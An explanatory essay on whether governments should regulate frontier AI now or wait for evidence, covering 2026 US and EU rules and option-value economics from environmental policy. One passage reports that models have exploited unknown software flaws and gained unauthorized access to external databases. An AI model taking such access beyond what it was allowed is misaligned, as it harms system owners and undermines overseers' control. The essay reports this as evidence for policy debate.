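# Regulating Frontier AI Now or Waiting to Learn: Option Value and Irreversibility

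## What is the choice between regulating frontier AI now and learning first?

Governments that want to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) can pass binding rules now, while evidence about those dangers is thin, or study the technology first and legislate later with better information. Waiting may allow permanent harm that an early rule would have prevented, while a bad early rule may permanently block benefits. Economists have studied such decisions since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if one of the options is irreversible and more information is on the way. Irreversibility here is a matter of degree, ranging from steps that are difficult or expensive to undo to those that are impossible to undo.

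### The technology in outline

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the companies that build them, which in the United States are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A general-purpose model can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry, while a specialized one might only read X-rays. The Center for Data Innovation explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that lawmakers single out frontier AI because it could pose unusually serious risks, "such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage". Frontier AI is hard to define in law because a wide definition burdens fairly harmless models, a narrow one misses dangerous models, and a frontier model becomes ordinary within about a year.

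A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images and computes a response. The response depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. During training, software feeds the model huge amounts of data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand, and developers discover many of them only by trying out the finished model. When the model is run, the weights stay fixed and the computer uses them to produce an answer.

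A model's finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the file for anyone to download and copy.

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. The figure cited most often in American debate is 10^26 operations. A single chip doing a hundred trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to do that many, so companies run tens of thousands of faster chips in parallel for months. Legislators have found compute a convenient trigger for legal rules because developers can estimate it before training starts. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

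One risk of regulating early is that a sensible threshold can become the wrong one within a few years. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Critics argued, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts, that without a way to update the threshold, the bill risked going out of date. It might have covered routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

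### What "regulate" covers

"Regulate" can refer to different measures, and much of the disagreement about timing shrinks once people specify which one they mean.

The lightest measures require disclosure. A developer must publish how it assesses and limits the worst risks and must report serious incidents to a public authority, but it may still build and release what it likes. California took this route in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Brookings, the state chose transparency over "control or capability restrictions", believing that disclosure would supply the information later policy needs. If audits are also required, an outsider checks whether the company does what it has published.

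Testing goes a step further, because someone other than the developer examines the model itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this, but Third Way notes that developers take part in its deeper checks voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in mid-2026 calling for independent tests before release and for a single body to set standards. They disagree about how much power the federal government should have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with authority to block a release.

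A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement. Under a power to block, a developer may release a model unless officials step in. Under a licensing requirement, the developer may not release the model, or may not train it, until officials agree. The difference matters most when officials have poor information, because a model they are unsure about is more likely to be released under a power to block and delayed under a licensing requirement.

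The strictest option is a ban on training runs above a certain size. A ban takes effect before a dangerous model exists, so it also prevents anyone from learning what that model would have been like. Proposals to slow development without halting it are slightly less strict.

People at every point on this scale also disagree about what to regulate. Some would regulate the uses of AI, such as lending decisions or medical diagnosis, and leave models alone. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), rules on use leave developers free to experiment, while rules on models put the burden on developers and leave users free, which may help the technology spread. The Carnegie analysis adds that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models. The choice of target also affects timing, because a rule on use can often wait until the use appears, but a rule meant to stop the release of a dangerous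 model has to be in force before the release.

The case for waiting is therefore much stronger against some measures than against others, and one can consistently support disclosure rules now while thinking it too soon for licences. A reporting duty puts little burden on developers, a legislature can repeal it without much regret, and it produces the information that advocates of waiting say is missing. A training ban gives up both benefits and knowledge for as long as it lasts. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, argues that governments should begin with mandated transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with changes in AI.

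### The dilemma, and when waiting is worth something

If governments regulate frontier AI early, they must rely on poor information. Their rules may target the wrong danger or the wrong models, and may stay in force even after the mistake is clear. If governments wait, the harm may happen first, or they may lose the means of preventing it. For example, a model they might have held back may already have been widely copied. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma". They see the law as a partial solution because it requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later policy.

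Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical before SB 53 passed have been documented in the year since. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. People who argued in 2025 for waiting to see whether such things would happen now have an answer, as do those who warned that they would happen while legislators waited.

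Learning something by waiting doesn't prove that waiting was wise. Suppose a homeowner suspects that the two-hundred-year-old oak beside her house is rotten, and a tree surgeon can come on Friday to drill into the trunk and find out. Waiting until Friday looks sensible for three reasons.

She has reason to wait only if three things are all true. First, felling the oak is hard to undo. If she were deciding where to put a potted lemon tree, she could put it anywhere today and move it next week. Second, more information is coming. Without a tree surgeon, she would know no more on Friday than on Monday. Third, she will still have a choice when the information arrives. If a gale is due on Wednesday, the oak may go through the roof before anyone has drilled it. Even when all three are true, waiting carries some risk, which she can reduce by sleeping at the other end of the house.

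With frontier AI, people dispute all three conditions. They also disagree about which act is the irreversible one, which was obvious with felling the oak. Supporters of early rules say it is releasing a model, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. Opponents say it is regulating, because a licensing agency's staff and the established companies that have paid to comply soon have reasons to resist repeal. Waiting therefore means delaying the model to supporters and delaying the law to opponents. Which side the argument favors depends on facts about models and laws that have to be established separately.

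Some information about frontier AI comes with time, as researchers publish their findings and testing methods improve. Other information may come only from building and using the systems, in which case stopping their use would also stop some of the learning. Waiting may also leave too little time to act, because legislatures often need years to pass a law, while developers release new models every few months.

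### The rules in force and in draft, December 2026

Three American states have enacted frontier AI laws, AEI reported in October: California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. The law is aimed at "catastrophic risk", defined as serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of $1 billion, The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports. New York enacted its law in late 2025 and Illinois in mid-2026, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires independent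 audits of large developers. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act as passed in 2024 presumes above 10^25 operations, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

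The United States has no comparable federal statute. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft went further. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which cites Reuters.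 The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. On November 19 three House members outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), presents the bill as a minimum that states may add to. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues instead that a federal law should replace the state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since called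 for strict limits, all on the same day, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on December 2 in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, but Congress has not yet passed any of these proposals.

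## How is the value of waiting for information calculated?

The homeowner with the doubtful oak can see that waiting until Friday is worth something, but she needs some arithmetic to tell whether it is worth more than what she loses by delaying. Arrow and Fisher supplied the method in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year. Arrow and Fisher's model has one irreversible project, two periods, and information that arrives between the periods.

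### The two-period model

A planner must decide whether to build on a wild valley now or leave it alone. If she builds now, the valley stays built in the later period, but if she leaves it alone, she can still choose either option then. She knows what building will yield, but not what the wild valley will be worth later, because a plant that grows there may or may not turn out to be useful. She finds out whether it is useful between the two periods.

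The calculation assumes that she will learn the same information whether she builds or waits. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call this a "very important assumption" and defend it for wild land, where people learn a species' worth by researching it rather than by bulldozing its habitat. The assumption fails for technologies that people understand only by using them.

Suppose building in the valley yields 10 in each of two periods. Left wild, the valley yields 4 now and either 0 or 30 later, with equal chances. If the planner builds now, she gets 10 + 10 = 20. If she preserves the valley but ignores what she will learn, she has to plan on an average later yield of 15. That is more than the 10 she would get from building later, so she plans to keep the valley wild and expects 4 + 15 = 19. On this comparison, she should build now.

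But she can do better than 19 by preserving the valley now and deciding whether to build once she learns if the plant is useful. If it proves useless, she builds and gets 10 instead of 0. If it proves useful, she keeps the valley and gets 30. Her expected total is 4 + (10 + 30)/2 = 24, so she should wait. The difference of 5 between 24 and 19 is the quasi-option value, the gain from expected learning, given that she does not build now.

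| How the planner reasons | Build now | Preserve now |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the coming news | 20 | 19 |
| She plans to act on the news | 20 | 24 |

In symbols, let D be what building yields in the later period and P the uncertain worth of the wild valley, and let E stand for an average over the possible outcomes. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], D).

In the valley, this value is 20 − 15 = 5. It can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore the news.

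The planner does not have to dislike risk for waiting to be valuable. She regards an even chance of 0 or 30 as equal to a certain 15, and waiting is still worth 5 more to her because half the time the news lets her replace a 0 with a 10. Fisher and Hanemann prove the general case from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the larger of two amounts is at least as large as the larger of their averages. A government that is indifferent to risk therefore has this reason to wait, as does one that dislikes risk. Economists already used the term "option value" for a quantity that did depend on attitudes to risk and could be negative. Fisher (1997) writes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he and Arrow called theirs "quasi-option value" to distinguish it.

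Let p be the chance that the valley turns out to be worth 30. A planner who ignores the news will preserve the valley only if 4 + 30p is more than 20, which requires p to be above 53 percent. A planner who will use the news should preserve it if 4 + 30p + 10(1 − p) is more than 20, which requires p to be above only 30 percent. The prospect of learning therefore reverses the decision for any p between 30 and 53 percent, not just at even odds. Below 30 percent, she should build at once, even though news is coming.

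For some problems, nobody can estimate the probabilities even roughly. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives catastrophic climate change as an example and suggests that waiting may still be worthwhile if it brings better information about those probabilities.

The news also has to be accurate enough to change the planner's decision. Suppose it comes from a survey that is right 60 percent of the time. The valley is worth 18 on average after a favorable survey and 12 after an unfavorable one. Both figures exceed the 10 she would get from building, so she would leave the valley wild either way and the survey is worth nothing to her. An unfavorable result would lead her to build only if the survey's accuracy were above two-thirds, and waiting for the survey beats building now only if its accuracy is above about 73 percent. *Uncertainty, Information,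 and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) makes the general point that the prospect of "learning" should not affect a planner's decision if she has no chance of discovering that it was wrong. By this standard, a year of AI safety research that could not change any government's policy would add no option value.

### Why the same valley has two option values

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the problem from finance in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treated a project as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly real-world step later, much as a stock option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price. Their measure of the value of waiting is the best result available to someone who may wait for news minus the best result available to someone who must choose now or never. For the valley, that is 24 − 20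 = 4.

So the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 4 and the quasi-option value is 5. The two measures coincide only in special cases, as other economists showed after Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains the difference. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner preserves the valley for now. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of preserving the valley, given that she will learn. Preserving the valley without any news would give her 19 instead of 20, a loss of 1. The news is worth 5, so the net value of preserving the valley is 4.

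The distinction matters in practice when waiting gives up a lot. Suppose building yields 15 in the first period and everything else is unchanged. Building now gives 25 and waiting gives 24, so the planner should build, and the Dixit-Pindyck value drops to zero. The quasi-option value is still 5, because the news would still be worth 5 to her if she waited. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't prove that anyone should wait, and someone who cites one in a policy debate also has to say how much would be lost by waiting.

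Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, the working paper behind the article, turns this into a rule. A project should go ahead now only if its net present value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and a "simple option value". Net present value is what the project is expected to yield, after costs, compared with never doing it. The simple option value is the worth of being able to do the project later even if no news comes. In the original valley, the net present value of building is 20 − 19 = 1. The simple option value is zero, because without news the planner would never choose to build later. Since 1 is less than the quasi-option value of 5, she waits.

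Traeger also shows that whether to wait depends on how patient the planner is. A project costs 1 and will pay either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so doing it today is worth 1 on average. If the planner waits a period, she learns the payoff and goes ahead only if it is 4. She then gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, but a period later. She should wait if she values a benefit next period at more than two-thirds of the same benefit today, and otherwise go ahead now.

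### Why a positive return is not enough

The best-known lesson of Dixit and Pindyck's book is that it can be better to delay a project even when it is worth doing. Their example is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. It costs 1,600 to build, a sunk cost that the firm cannot recover if it changes its mind. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there.

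The conference paper *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) calculates both option values for a widget factory at an interest rate of 10 percent. Building now has a net present value of 600, so an ordinary appraisal would approve the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, so the firm should wait. The difference of 173 is the Dixit-Pindyck value. The delay itself would cost the firm about 55, but waiting also lets it avoid owning a factory when widgets are cheap, which saves it an average of 227, the quasi-option value.

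If the firm builds now, it gives up the option to wait. Dixit and Pindyck, quoted in the OECD chapter, call this lost option "an opportunity cost that must be included" in the cost of the investment. The factory then costs 1,600 in money and 773 in lost opportunity, a total of 2,373, while its expected revenue is worth only 2,200. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) had already stated that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

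Supporters of a frontier AI law that would be hard to repeal, or of a model release that nobody could reverse, therefore have to show both that its expected good outweighs its expected harm and that acting today is better than acting next year with better information.

### What the news itself is worth

The value of information, an older measure from decision theory, is the most a person would pay to learn something before choosing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, relates it to Arrow and Fisher's measure. Without news, the valley planner would build and get 20. With news she gets 24, so she would pay up to 4 for it. The quasi-option value of 5 is what the news would be worth to a planner who was not allowed to build yet. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call it a *conditional* value of information, and they show that it is never smaller than the ordinary kind.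 In the version where building yields 15 at once, the planner would build with or without the news, so she would pay nothing for it, but the conditional value is still 5.

Graham-Tomasi also interprets the number as a tax on building now. With a tax of 5, the original planner will correctly wait even if she ignores the news, because 20 − 5 is less than 19. The planner with the more profitable first period will still build under the same tax, as she should.

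Estimating the value of waiting in dollars takes a good deal of guesswork. Fisher and Hanemann try it for a mountainous tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a search had turned up a wild perennial relative of corn that is immune to several major corn viruses. They place the decision at about 1976, the year before the discovery. They assume a 25 percent chance that preserving the tract will bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it will, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits are then $3.111 billion for development and only $0.763 billion for preservation. Even so, the option value is $328 million. Development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the prospect of learning more would develop for any immediate advantage. Fisher and Hanemann call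 the example partly hypothetical, and the result is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the two assumed probabilities.

Other estimates vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the price respondents put on giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. The OECD concludes that the size of the gain has to be measured case by case. High stakes alone don't show that it is large for frontier AI.

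### When expected learning favors more commitment now

Arrow and Fisher's planner faces an all-or-nothing choice. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) shows that, for such choices, the prospect of better information can never make a completely irreversible step more attractive, whatever the planner's attitude to risk. The result also holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave any fraction of a stretch of farmland. The more she expects to learn before her next decision, the less she paves today.

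The result can fail when people choose how much to do, rather than whether to act, and today's choice directly affects tomorrow's welfare. Epstein's example is a saver who will soon learn her future rate of return. She should sometimes spend more in the meantime, even though spending is the irreversible choice. The information will help her divide her remaining money better between later years, which in effect makes her richer. If she strongly prefers steady consumption, she should enjoy part of that gain now.

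Epstein gives a general test for whether a planner who expects better information should commit more or less now. Better information will move her beliefs further from where they are today, in one direction or the other. She should commit less if this wider spread of possible beliefs lowers the average benefit of committing slightly more now, and more if it raises that average. In many realistic problems, neither holds in every case, and the direction then depends on the particular numbers.

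Climate policy is such a problem. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. When they added uncertainty and learning to an existing empirical model of warming, they report, the expectation of better information justified smaller cuts in the present for most parameter values. Many economists had taken Arrow and Fisher to imply the opposite, that governments should cut emissions harder now because better climate science was on its way. But a government that emits too much today can usually make up for it with deeper cuts later, and it can choose the size of those cuts better once it knows how bad the damage is. The irreversibility constrains it only if it would later want emissions below zero.

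Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied how the prospect of better science affects decisions now when harm builds up with use. For a standard family of utility functions, they found that this prospect justifies more caution now, even without any irreversibility, if a number called relative risk aversion is below one. Above one, the prospect of learning by itself favors less caution while irreversibility favors more, so the net effect is ambiguous. They note that published estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100. Attitudes to risk made no difference in the valley example, but they can determine whether the prospect of learning justifies more caution when the choice is gradual and the harm accumulates.

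Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think the exceptions have had too much attention. They argue that the original result holds widely, and that the saver's case comes from her reluctance to shift consumption between years and has little to do with risk. Part of their defense relies on a new definition, under which the prospect of learning should move a planner toward whichever choice leaves her most flexible. In one example, a firm must fix the size of its plant before it knows the price of its product. The flexible choice is a small plant if workers can easily replace machines, and a large one if they can't. The definition preserves the principle, but applying it requires working out which choice is most flexible.

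For frontier AI, much depends on whether a decision is closer to all-or-nothing or can be adjusted by degree. Publishing a particular model's weights is all-or-nothing, so the simple result applies and the prospect of learning favors waiting, provided that the information will arrive even if the weights are withheld and the publisher can still act on it. The overall pace of deployment is more adjustable. If its harms build up gradually and governments can slow it more sharply later, the prospect of learning might justify going somewhat faster today, just as it justified smaller emissions cuts in the Ulphs' model.

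### Which act counts as building

Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy toward an activity with uncertain and irreversible environmental costs will "generally involve some restriction of the activity". Their model assumes that the activity is irreversible and that the planner can lift the restriction, so the conclusion doesn't automatically extend to permanent regulation. Suppose that the planner, worried about losing the valley, signs a law that preserves it forever. She then gets 4 + 15 = 19 and can't act on the news. Waiting is worth 24 and building is worth 20, so the permanent law is the worst of the three choices. Graham-Tomasi saw that this could happen in practice, since it might be politically impossible to remove legal protection from a wilderness once a legislature had granted it.

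The same numbers can therefore support either side of the AI debate, depending on whether "building" stands for publishing a powerful model's weights or for creating a licensing agency that no later legislature could close. The calculation favors whichever act can be undone. If neither can be fully undone, waiting also causes irreversible losses, which the valley model leaves out.

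## What if both acting and waiting are irreversible?

Economists have studied this case most closely in pollution control. If a government waits, gases that linger in the atmosphere will do damage for decades, whatever later governments decide. But if it makes power companies install scrubbers to clean their exhaust, they can't get the money back if the pollution proves harmless. Compared with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, lasting pollution is a reason to act sooner, and sunk spending is a reason to act later.

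### Pindyck's pollution model

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal version 2000) includes both irreversibilities in one model. In its main example, factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the stock currently does $20 of damage a year. That figure varies randomly as farming methods, populations and tastes change, so people know the current damage but not the future damage. Society can end the emissions permanently at any time by spending $2 billion that it can't recover.

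The policy would pass an ordinary appraisal now. A ton emitted today does $20 of damage this year and a little less each year afterwards. At a discount rate of 4 percent, that damage adds up to $333. Preventing 300,000 tons every year forever is worth $2.5 billion, so the policy has a net value of $0.5 billion. By this reasoning, society should adopt it whenever annual damage exceeds $16 a ton.

Pindyck's answer is to wait until the damage reaches $32. As with the widget factory, acting now uses up an option. With damage at $20 the option is worth $0.78 billion, more than the $0.5 billion from adopting now. To find the trigger, he looks for the level of damage at which holding the option stops being worth more than using it. The option's value turns out to be proportional to the damage raised to a power g, where g is the positive solution of

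½σ²g(g − 1) + αg − r = 0.

Here r is the discount rate, α is the average growth rate of the damage, and σ is its volatility. A volatility of 20 percent means that the damage typically moves up or down by about a fifth in a year. The new trigger is then

trigger = g/(g − 1) × ordinary trigger.

If the damage has no tendency to grow or shrink, α is zero and g = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). With a 4 percent discount rate and 20 percent volatility, g is 2 and the multiplier is also 2. The policy must therefore be expected to prevent damage worth twice what it costs.

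| Volatility of the damage | Multiplier | Annual damage per ton that triggers the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $16 |
| 10% | 1.4 | $23 |
| 20% | 2 | $32 |
| 40% | 3.7 | $60 |

Pindyck points out that the range of plausible volatilities is much wider than the range of plausible discount rates, though debates about environmental policy often center on the discount rate. The multiplier is sound when damage rises in proportion to the stock, and Framstad (2011), in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, gave a complete proof for that case. Framstad also showed that Pindyck's solution was wrong for damage that rises with the square of the stock. Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, acknowledged errors in two of Pindyck's papers and computed numerical solutions instead.

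### Why uncertainty favors delay in the model

In Pindyck's example, waiting a year costs only about $20 million on net. The added emissions will eventually do about $100 million of damage, but delaying the $2 billion expense saves about $80 million in interest. Society also gets another year of information before committing the money. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy changes the whole future path of emissions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

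The pollution's permanence affects the decision only by lowering the ordinary trigger. If the pollutant never decayed, each ton would do more total damage, and the ordinary trigger would fall from $16 to about $11. Uncertainty would still double that, to about $21, so society should still wait at the present $20.

A simpler version shows how sensitive the choice can be to one assumption. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001), society must either adopt the policy today or decide in ten years, when annual damage will settle at $10 or $30 a ton with equal chances. Waiting is better by $87 million if the pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, but acting now is better by $162 million if it decays at 1 percent.

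If the damage will instead settle at zero or $40, waiting is better at either decay rate, even though the average is still $20. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". Society still adopts the policy if the news is bad, but avoids its cost if the news is good. The less harmful the pollution turns out to be, the less society has lost by waiting.

Pindyck also considers a policy that society can partly reverse. With the $10 and $30 outcomes and 2 percent decay, acting now is better if repealing the policy after ten years would recover at least about three-quarters of the $2 billion. An expensive policy can therefore be worth adopting early if repealing it would stop most of the expense.

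### Why climate models often favored delay

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined this conflict in general terms. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. According to the review *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006), whether expecting to learn more justifies more or less pollution control today depends on how quickly the gases decay compared with how quickly the equipment wears out, and on the expected benefits of cutting emissions.

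Models fitted to climate data mostly supported delay. Kolstad added learning to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and found that only the sunk cost of pollution control affected the best policy. In the model, warming was slow enough that governments could always correct for past emissions by cutting slightly more later. Fisher and Narain also used figures from DICE and found in 2003 that sunk investment had a much larger effect than long-lasting greenhouse gases.

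These results depend on the limit that mattered in the Ulphs' model, which is that emissions can't go below zero. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), irreversible warming adds option value to early action only if there is some chance of hitting such a limit. That chance looked negligible because warming is slow. Still, Kolstad's climate model did not support doing nothing. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, he reported that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could leave more flexibility.

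The kind of uncertainty also matters. In another version of his model, Pindyck fixed the damage done by a given amount of pollution, let the amount fluctuate, and again found that uncertainty favored delay. Saphores (2002), in *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, noticed that this version allowed the amount of pollution to fall below zero. At the highest uncertainty Pindyck considered, adding a floor at zero lowered the amount of pollution that should trigger action from 25.75 million tons to 18.5 million.

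Saphores then supposed that the fluctuations grow with the stock, as they would if more greenhouse gas made the weather more erratic. Under this assumption, society should act at once if uncertainty is high enough, because the expected damage grows without limit as uncertainty increases, while the cost of the policy stays the same. At low uncertainty, the irreversible damage could outweigh the irreversible cost of the policy and favor acting, or the reverse could hold and favor waiting, depending on the values assumed.

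### A model in which lasting pollution wins

Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, argue that earlier models favored more pollution because only the sunk cost of policy had any real effect in them. In Pindyck's model, emissions continue at a fixed rate until the policy stops them. Pommeret and Prieur instead let society choose how much to emit before then. Each unit of emissions brings a fixed economic benefit and adds to a stock of pollution whose damage rises with the square of its size. Since emissions can't go below zero, society can be stuck with more pollution than it wants. It can, once only, pay a sunk cost to cut the stock immediately to the level it wants.

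Without that clean-up option, uncertainty lowers the stock of pollution that society should allow. Pommeret and Prieur multiply the ordinary target by b/(1 + b), where b is a positive number that falls as uncertainty rises. This multiplier is below one and so tightens the limit on pollution, unlike Pindyck's, which is above one and delays the policy.

The clean-up option works in the other direction, because a society that can clean up cheaply has less to fear from polluting. Which effect is larger therefore depends on the price of cleaning up. Pommeret and Prieur find that the two cancel out at a price of about 10, while the price they take from DICE is $27.28 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. At the DICE price, the irreversibility of pollution has the larger effect, and society should pollute less than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities. In their introduction and conclusion,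 they attribute this result to the irreversibility of the policy, but in their model a sunk policy cost favors *more* pollution.

They still agree with Pindyck that more uncertainty means adopting the policy later. But while society waits, it should pollute less in their model than in his. A government could follow both pieces of advice without contradiction by postponing an expensive permanent program and restraining the activity in the meantime.

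The price comparison is best taken as an illustration. In the journal version, *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* (2013), the policy speeds up the natural absorption of pollution, and a numerical example replaces the calibration.

### Tipping points

Most of the models that favored delay left out catastrophes. Pindyck's 2006 review describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe may occur at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. If the chance of catastrophe doesn't depend on pollution, people should pollute more, since polluting less wouldn't lower the risk. If the chance rises steeply with the stock of pollution, they should pollute less. If it rises slowly, the best choice could be to pollute more or less.

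*The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) adds sunk investment to this kind of model. It finds that a more permanent pollutant calls for more long-run investment in pollution control, while making that investment harder to recover doesn't change the amount called for. This result holds under certain conditions when the risk of catastrophe depends on the stock of pollutant, but it fails under some other definitions of the two irreversibilities. The planner in the model never learns anything, so the model can't show the value of waiting for information.

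Pindyck concluded in his review that research had not settled whether to cut emissions sharply right away or gradually. Models with catastrophes tended to support stricter policy, but their builders had largely assumed the catastrophes rather than inferring them from evidence.

A tipping point can also make a policy come too late. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) compares the level of damage at which harm becomes irreversible with the level at which an expensive policy becomes worth its sunk cost. Society can avoid the permanent harm if the policy becomes worthwhile before the tipping point, but if the tipping point comes first, the harm is inevitable even under the best available policy.

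Their example is the Asian carp, which has spread north through the Mississippi and could reach the Great Lakes through the Illinois waterway. Once established there, it would be impossible to eradicate. Keeping it out means spending money that can't be recovered, perhaps on a threat that would never have materialized. These sunk costs raise the threshold at which a policy becomes worthwhile, which can make an avoidable invasion inevitable. Anyone who applied Pindyck's multiplier to the carp without checking for a tipping point might wait too long to keep the fish out of Lake Michigan.

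Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, report that sunk costs have often had a larger effect than irreversible damage, and reconsider that result when the tipping point is unknown. Either a critical level of damage or a random event triggers the permanent harm, depending on the case. They suggest that some long-running policy disputes come from different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is and what counts as precaution. An earlier abstract by Sims under the same title lists "political inflexibility" beside sunk costs as a source of irreversibility. Graham-Tomasi saw the same obstacle in wilderness protection.

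### From pollution to frontier AI

Frontier AI can involve both kinds of loss, because nobody can recover money spent complying with a needless law or recall a model that strangers have copied. Kolstad's result therefore applies, and knowing that both losses are irreversible isn't enough to decide whether to act or wait. Pindyck's lesson about partly reversible policy also applies, so a law whose costs mostly end on repeal needs less evidence to justify it than one whose costs are sunk.

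Pommeret and Prieur's model suggests that the decision depends partly on the cost of cleaning up. As that cost rises without limit, society never cleans up, and its best policy approaches the one it would choose if pollution were the only thing it could not reverse. Published weights are close to this extreme. Harms that developers can stop by changing a model on their own servers are much cheaper to clean up.

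These numbers can't be applied to AI. Nobody has measured how volatile the damage from AI is, so there is no basis for choosing a multiplier of 1.4 over one of 3.7. Garcia, in a paper for the Central Bank of Luxembourg, points out that the decision-maker in Pindyck's model observes the state of the environment perfectly at every moment. Governments don't have such complete information about AI.

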